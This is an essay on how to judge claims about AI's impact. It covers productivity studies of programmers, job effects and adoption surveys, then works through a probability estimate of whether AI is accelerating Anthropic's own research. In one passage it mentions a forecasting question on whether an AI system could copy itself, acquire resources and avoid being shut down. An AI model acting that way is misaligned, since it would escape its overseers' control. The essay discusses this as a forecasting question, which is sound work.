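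If organisations are what slows AI down, a new benchmark record is no evidence against the theory. The 2025 guide accepts this and tells readers that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change their minds. This position is consistent, but it means we have to test the theory against measurements of work and output.

### The electric motor and the computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David answered in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that the same thing had happened with electricity.

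In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners therefore packed their machines close to the engine, often on several floors, and a fault in the shaft could stop them all. Most of the first owners to buy an electric motor used it to turn the same shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and switch off the ones they weren't using.

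Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. By 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and reaching half took about another twenty years. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to electric motors. Owners had good reasons to wait. A new factory building was often not worth its price until the old one wore out, and few engineers knew how to design one.

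Computers seemed to follow the same course. American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, and by nearly 3 per cent a year over the next decade. But Krugman, another economist, thinks that people rely too heavily on the example of electrification. He gives equal weight to the computer boom, which ended disappointingly early, and to the great boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by a radical new technology. A long delay before a technology raises productivity doesn't guarantee that the gain will be large, and a jump in productivity in 2027 would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

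AI should also take effect faster than electric motors did, because an office can use a new model on the computers it already has, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and put up a building. The analogy gives a good reason to expect a delay, but no reason to expect one of forty years.

### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

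The trial had too few participants to measure the slowdown precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The participants also knew their own code unusually well, so AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer. The trial is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable, since even experts who had just done the work thought AI had sped them up.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial, and 4 per cent less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR called the results unreliable because many developers would no longer work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one completed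 none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger than its estimate. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people online nevertheless reported the follow-up as proof of an 18 per cent boost. Anyone who still cites the 2025 slowdown as a fact about AI in general makes a similar mistake, because METR believes developers now work faster with AI than they did then.

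In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable by March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Writing software and finishing it

A programmer who writes code faster may not finish more products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using three generations of tools together: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the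 developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the fall from 17.3 to 1.3 by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, test it and decide when to release it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when it can't replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. We can see what this implies with a simplified, one-step version of their model that gives the two inputs equal weight:

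Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the human work that follows, and the power of −3 comes from the elasticity (1 − 1/0.25). If A and H are both 1, then Y is 1. Doubling A raises Y to about 1.21. If A becomes infinite, its term disappears and Y reaches only 1.26, so even free and instant code would raise output by only about a quarter. This limit assumes that H stays the same. If AI also doubled what people could review and test, Y would double.

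Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss a large benefit. The researchers matched developers carefully and tested their method on tools without AI, but the developers chose when to adopt AI, so some of the increase after adoption may reflect people who were about to start a busy project anyway.

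A different method gave a much smaller figure. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) ran a program trained to recognise AI-written code on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and had raised the number of contributions by 3.6 per cent. The 3.6 per cent is an average that includes people who barely use AI, and most of the data predate agents.

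In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) treat the GitHub results as support for their account of software engineering. They say engineers decide what to build, write the code, and take responsibility for delivering it, and that AI has mainly sped up the coding. A 2019 review found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time on coding, depending on the study. Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about the present, but their prediction is harder to test. They argue that once AI can make a decision, making it no longer gives a firm any advantage, and people move on to higher-level decisions. They could say this after any advance in AI, so the number of engineers firms employ is a better test than a description of what engineers do.

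### Jobs and young workers

Several companies have blamed AI for job cuts. The payments company Block announced 4,000 redundancies in February 2026 and cited better models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. They found a similar mismatch between the stated reason and the company's circumstances in every such story they examined. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 per cent had made them because of AI already in use.

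Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass redundancy. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This count may understate AI's role, because a company that boasts about AI to investors may not want to admit to regulators that AI replaced people.

Firms can also reduce their staff by hiring less. Narayanan and Kapoor report an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave about 9 per cent fewer jobs than otherwise, a substantial effect even if nobody lost a job.

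Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. A year later, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), they put the shortfall at 19 per cent, but did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

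Remote work could instead explain why firms hire fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI. Most of these jobs involve computer work that people can do from home. Beginners learn less when nobody experienced sits nearby. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at one large company received more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. A firm that lets its staff work from home might therefore stop hiring beginners even if AI did not exist.

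Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested this in their 2025 version by leaving out jobs that people can do remotely, and still found a decline among the young. Remote work also surged in 2020, more than two years before the gap began to open. That timing fits AI better than remote work, but it doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies that had overhired began to cut back. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

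### The advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was completely obvious that within five years deep learning would do better than the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Narayanan uses this as a warning in his lectures, since employment of radiologists has grown.

Hinton based advice about employment on a forecast about capability. The forecast was too early but not foolish. By 2023 a Swedish trial with 80,000 women had found that using AI to read breast scans cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent without detecting fewer cancers. But Prospect reports that systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have often failed in real hospitals.

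The advice failed more clearly. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. It cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time they spend on images, it would save 18 per cent of their working day. Hospitals would then need just as many radiologists if the number of patients rose by about 22 per cent (1 divided by 0.82), and faster, cheaper scans encourage doctors to order more.

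Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He could still prove right about the direction. Narayanan also cites cash machines, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But the number of American tellers has fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers switched to phone banking. Employment can grow for decades after a machine takes over part of a job, then shrink when a later technology removes the need for the job.

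### Adoption and the 95 per cent claim

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). The survey counts a firm that uses AI once to write an advertisement the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents.

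McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, in which firms adopt AI before making the organisational changes that let them profit from it. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has some reason to find both enthusiasm for AI and disappointment with the results.

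People who think AI is useless to business usually cite the claim, attributed to MIT in August 2025 headlines, that 95 per cent of companies' AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. The researchers reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected 153 answers from managers at industry conferences.

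The GenAI Divide (2025) found that 60 per cent of organisations had looked at AI tools built for specific tasks, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into use successfully. The 95 per cent failure rate in the headlines therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate was 75 per cent, which is still high but much lower than the headline figure.

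The report also counted a pilot as successful only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and it relied partly on interviews. A pilot that saved time without anyone measuring it would have counted as a failure. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40 per cent of organisations reporting that they had deployed them, and many employees used their own accounts without telling their employers. The report was hardly a dismissal of AI, since NANDA develops systems for connecting agents and the report recommended agents that learn from experience as the remedy. McKinsey's 37 per cent is better evidence for a sceptic because it comes from a larger survey that includes a comparable question every year.

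### Revenue and faster adoption

Agents may shorten the last two stages. An agent can operate a firm's existing software, write programs that connect systems, and help plan new ways of working, whereas a motor could not redesign the factory around it. Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped to swap one source of power for another without changing anything else. His comparison shows that replacing one part may bring little benefit, but it doesn't rule out a machine that helps with the reorganisation.

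Customer spending is the best evidence that a technology is moving quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and has since roughly tripled if the unconfirmed press reports for 2026 are right. Hanania, a commentator, writes that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, whereas those who expect it to bring boundless wealth or catastrophe listen to industry insiders. Revenue is a market indicator, and in this case it supports those who expected fast change.

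Revenue is limited evidence of impact. Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, which assumes that customers will stay. Some of those customers are start-ups spending investors' money. Buyers may also be mistaken about the benefit, as the developers in METR's first trial were, although a firm that renews an expensive contract after a year has had time to notice. By the same reports, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of the American economy, and many of their customers are abroad, so their sales can triple in a year while the productivity statistics hardly change.

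Revenue is good evidence against the view that nobody has a use for AI, and some evidence that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted electric motors. It doesn't show whether firms have reorganised.

### What to expect by late 2028

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the world of 2027 would look "pretty much like" the world of 2025, which is too vague to score. They also made a more definite prediction, which can be checked in forecasting tournaments, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Dario Amodei made the clearest forecast on the other side. He said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise American unemployment, then 4.2 per cent, to between 10 and 20 per cent.

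Neither side has given numerical forecasts for most of the measures that would distinguish their views, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Measure | Latest evidence | If reorganisation takes decades | If agents shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 22% | About 35%, at the recent pace | Well over half |
| Firms reporting an effect on profits | 37%, unchanged in a year | A slow rise | A sharp rise as large firms expand their use of agents |
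| Software releases by developers using AI | Up 30%, against 180% for commits | Releases still far behind | Releases catching up |
| Employment of US software engineers | Growing more slowly than it would without AI | Continued growth | A fall, without a recession to explain it |
| US unemployment | No sign yet of mass displacement by AI | No large rise caused by AI | A clear rise, led by office workers |

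A wider gap between young workers and their peers would fit either view, since Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to slow hiring before it causes redundancies. Rapid adoption with no change in releases or profits would favour their view. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves, though they think trials, regulation and people's habits would slow the effects even then. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they are probably right that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. But she believes AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and employment figures would not measure that change.

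## How to respond to a claim about AI's impact

Forecasts of slow change could prove wrong if AI takes over its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (R&D), up from less than 1 per cent in February. The following procedure is a way to judge such a claim without dismissing it or accepting it uncritically.

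1. Restate the claim so that it could be proved wrong by a date. Otherwise both sides can say they were right whatever happens.
2. Say which kind of impact it concerns. Proof that a machine can do something is not proof of an economic effect or a danger.
3. Start from more than one reference class, because a single class can settle the answer before any evidence comes in.
4. Ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Evidence that we would see either way tells us nothing.
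5. Look for independent tests, since an interested party's announcement, by Bayes' rule, usually moves a probability only a little.
6. State a probability. One person's "might" means 5 per cent and another's means 60, and nobody can score either.
7. Write down in advance what would change that probability. Once a result is in, people find it easy to explain away.
8. Decide separately what to do. A small chance of great harm can justify preparation, and some claims that are almost certainly true call for none.

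### What "leads" means

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the 26 per cent figure along with data on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5. Campbell (2026) reported in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, including the 26 per cent at AL4.

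The definition describes something like a capable junior employee whose manager has assigned a job and will check the result, although the word "leads" may suggest a head of research who decides what the company should study.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other work records, and its own models did the rating. It concedes, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. A modest error could matter a great deal. Suppose the raters wrongly promoted one in five AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other mistakes. If x is the true percentage of tasks that Claude led, and 90 per cent of tasks are at AL3 or AL4, then

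x + 0.2 × (90 − x) = 26

and x is only 10. The February figure is some evidence against so large an error. If Claude was already collaborating on half of the tasks by then, the same raters would have wrongly counted about 10 per cent of all tasks as led, and they counted less than 1.

A testable version of the claim is that, by the end of 2027, outside raters applying Anthropic's definition to a random sample of tasks from August 2026 will put the share at 20 per cent or more. The probability of this seems to be about 70 per cent, and the main reason for doubt is leniency in the raters.

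### From a share of tasks to a rate of progress

Most people who repeated the 26 per cent figure cared less about who does the work than about whether AI is speeding up the development of more powerful AI. The figure is not enough to show whether that separate claim is true.

This calculation assumes the shares are of working time, though Anthropic may have weighted them differently. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the 64 per cent of work at AL3. The next two estimates assume that supervising the led tasks takes a fifth of the time those tasks used to take, and that the remaining 10 per cent of work goes at its old speed. If AI saves a tenth of the time on AL3 tasks, the total time falls to 0.052 + 0.576 + 0.1 = 0.728 of what it was, and the work goes 1.4 times as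 fast. If AI saves half the time on those tasks, the work goes 2.1 times as fast. The published figure is the same in both cases. These estimates ignore the time researchers spend waiting for computers to run their experiments.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) that existing data, mainly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much of AI R&D has been automated. They proposed tracking several other measures, including the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital.

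The claim to test is therefore that using AI made Anthropic's models improve at least 1.5 times as fast in October 2026 as they would have without it. The next outside team to examine the company's records will judge the claim, and nobody wins if no team reports by the end of 2027.

### Two places to start

One reference class is careful measurements of AI's effect on finished work, which include METR's two trials with programmers and the two large studies of GitHub. None of the four found a gain as large as 50 per cent. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next such study finds one is 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. That estimate is probably too low, because the programmers in these studies mostly had older tools than Anthropic's staff.

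The other class is how often AI has exceeded the expectations of people who follow it closely. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.) In AI Digest's survey for 2025, four of six measures ended above the median forecast, which gives 5 in 8, or 62.5 per cent. This figure is too high, because it counts results that only narrowly beat the forecast, as one of the four did.

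A reader who gives the two classes equal weight starts at about 40 per cent.

### Evidence from before November

A company would very probably publish a figure like 26 per cent if AI had sped up its research by half, and might well publish it if its staff had only handed over many easy jobs. The table puts these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.6, the same numbers as for the invented company in the discussion of hype. Anthropic does sometimes qualify its boasts. According to Tom's Hardware, it admitted in June that an eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstated the real gain.

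A system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with a model, had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This counts slightly against the claim, but progress can become 1.5 times as fast without doubling. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That estimate comes from the same company, and probably from the same kind of records, as the 26 per cent, so it would be a mistake to count it as independent evidence.

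The best-known criticism is the futurist Ramez Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, which uses OpenAI's internal data. Without help, models finished only 86 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they could finish 80 per cent of the time stayed at about 15 minutes from January to July. Naam also pointed to the empty top level of Anthropic's scale. These are good reasons to doubt that AI can do research alone, but weaker reasons to doubt that it speeds up human researchers, and the figures on short tasks come from a different company. Naam's main conclusion is about a third claim, that self-improvement will run away. He thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself.

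In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are very few, but the failure is consistent with Claude carrying out tasks well while people still have to decide which results are worth having.

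### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

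METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess of perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled and 80 per cent of the increase is due to AI, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is enough to support the claim. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.24 times, which is too low to support it.

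METR accepts no payment for such work, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding harder to attribute to wishful thinking.

However, Anthropic could remove anything it had not already made public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help rivals go faster. That reason is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic, and readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

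Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two weaknesses that METR identified in its own analysis. The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, METR also thought some growth rates might still be rising.

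The staff's impressions add little evidence. Those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is hard to reconcile with models improving twice as fast, unless bottlenecks cancel out nearly all of the gain or people misjudge their own productivity, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

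Some sceptics answered that Anthropic's progress comes from its spending on computers, which is growing even faster. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports this objection from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Both may be right, because steady growth in computing power can drive much of the progress without explaining why progress sped up.

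### The probability and what would change it

The table's second and third columns give a judgement of how likely each piece of evidence was if the claim is true and if it is false. The remaining columns show the probability that the claim is true after each piece of evidence, for readers who start from three different probabilities.

| Evidence | If true | If false | Pessimistic start | Equal weight | Optimistic start |
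|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 17% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Anthropic's 26 per cent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 23% | 50% | 71% |
| No sustained doubling | 0.6 | 0.8 | 18% | 42% | 65% |
| Naam's criticism | 0.6 | 0.8 | 14% | 36% | 58% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.75 | 12% | 31% | 53% |
| METR's investigation | 0.6 | 0.12 | 40% | 69% | 85% |

Before November, a reader with the pessimistic starting estimate could reasonably have given the claim a 12 per cent chance of being true, and one with the optimistic estimate 53 per cent. METR's report raises every reader's estimate considerably, because the report is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Readers who think the missing evidence reduces that ratio to two end at 21, 47 or 69 per cent, depending on where they started. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how far to trust METR, and anyone who still answers 2 per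 cent should explain which numbers in the table are wrong.

The calculation multiplies the pieces together as though they were independent, but they are not fully independent. Anthropic's figure and METR's both depend on Anthropic's records, so a fault in those records would weaken both.

For the seventh step, suppose a second outside team would confirm a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1. The three readers' estimates would rise to 84, 95 and 98 per cent if the team confirms the claim, and fall to 13, 33 and 56 per cent if it does not. Each reader thus commits to an update before seeing the result. Such a test may come soon, because Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its systems. McCandlish has also promised the company's own analysis, but another report by Anthropic about itself should not change anyone's estimate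 much.

Naam's second sceptical essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, ends with things to track and predictions about newly released data, and he says he will revise his view as evidence comes in. Some of the people most worried about AI have revised theirs quickly. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes several forecasters who moved their dates earlier after METR's report. He thinks the direction is right but warns that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

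### When sceptics and the worried work together

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the seventh step on a much larger claim. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of comparable severity. The worried half were all experts on the subject, and the sceptical half were mostly superforecasters. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, because the opponents design the inquiry together. The participants read each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds.

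By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants said how far each answer would move them, and on average they expected the answer to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the two sides by about one. This means that people who disagree about 2100 may agree about most of what will happen by 2030, and neither side can expect the next few years to prove it right.

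The two groups disagreed less about the longer run. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40. Severe harm included extinction, a great fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the dispute was therefore about the speed and severity of the harm. The institute also judged that the groups differed over the burden of proof. Sceptics wanted strong evidence before giving up the assumption that such catastrophes do not happen, while the worried group thought building something cleverer than ourselves was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise. More discussion might not settle that difference, and we can't infer how common either attitude is from 22 people chosen for their disagreement.

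### Uncertainty is not safety

METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, and most of its evidence is secret. It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody knows anything and so there is nothing to do. Scott Alexander named this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in March 2023. In its simplest form, the fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written on his blog Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the results of a change as large as AI. Cowen thought extinction was one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied that if an alien starship were approaching Earth, we would know almost nothing about its crew, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax. Ignorance about an outcome should move our estimate of its probability away from 0 as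 well as from 100 per cent.

Cowen had a better argument than the one in the fallacy. He argued that if we can't foresee the effects of building AI, we can't foresee the effects of holding it back either, and he feared that a country which stopped would leave the technology to its rivals. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that a pause is safe. But it calls for comparing two risky courses using the best estimates available, not for treating one as harmless because its risks are hard to measure.

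In the worked example, readers who give the claim a 40 per cent chance of being true and those who give it 85 per cent can agree on measures that impose little burden. thezvi passes on the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that the public report lacks. Under the rule used earlier for warnings of upheaval, a step with so little burden would be worth taking even at 12 per cent. A long halt to training would impose a far greater burden. To justify it, someone would have to show not only that the claim about speed is true, but also that faster progress brings serious danger and that the halt would reduce it. METR assesses speed and danger separately. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early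 warning threshold for automated research, but still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Pascal's mugging

The opposite mistake is to let any imaginable catastrophe decide everything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger asks what chance Pascal gives him of keeping his word, then names a reward large enough to make up for the low odds. If the chance is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) and the reward is 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life, the expected gain is 1,000 days, which is worth more than the wallet.

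Someone can argue about AI in the same way. If extinction would prevent 10²⁰ future lives, then even a one in a trillion chance of it means an expected loss of 100 million lives, and almost any sacrifice seems worth making to remove that chance. But the argument works equally well for the other side. An opponent can imagine that slowing AI will prevent the discovery of a cure for some future plague, give that a one in a trillion chance too, and demand the same sacrifice to speed AI up.

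Philosophers disagree about how to treat tiny chances of enormous outcomes. Some put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter. Others would ignore chances below some threshold, though any particular threshold is hard to justify. A third reply is that a promise should be less credible the larger it is, since anyone can invent a larger number. In practice, it helps to ask what evidence the probability is based on and whether the proposed action would change that probability. If nobody can give a reason for choosing one in a trillion over one in a trillion trillion, multiplying the probability by the size of the outcome does not give a meaningful estimate.

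Multiplying a small probability by a large loss can be ordinary prudence rather than a Pascal's mugging, so long as the precaution would lower the risk. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 1 in 830, and people routinely insure their houses against risks of that order. The figure came from forecasters with good records who had gone through the opposing arguments, though one can still think it much too low or much too high.

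### Whether people can learn to do this

Psychologists have tested whether training improves people's skill at stating probabilities. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics, with questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to a training course lasting less than an hour. The course taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past cases, average different estimates and watch for common biases.

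In each of the four years, trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than untrained ones. A 10 per cent improvement would turn a score of 0.20 into 0.18, which is small but remarkable for an hour's training. Calibration had less room to improve, as Don Moore and colleagues found that the tournament's forecasters were only about 3 percentage points too confident on average. Training reduced this overconfidence. A later analysis by Ville Satopää and colleagues suggested that training helped mainly by making forecasts less erratic, rather than by correcting bias or giving people more information.

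The volunteers chose to spend their spare time forecasting, and most questions had answers within a year. Nobody has shown that the same hour of training helps with a claim about AI in 2040, and it could be decades before anyone can score those forecasts. The part of the course on comparable cases may matter most, since forecasters who mentioned such cases in their written reasons tended to be more accurate. This is a correlation, though, and careful people may be more likely to mention comparable cases.
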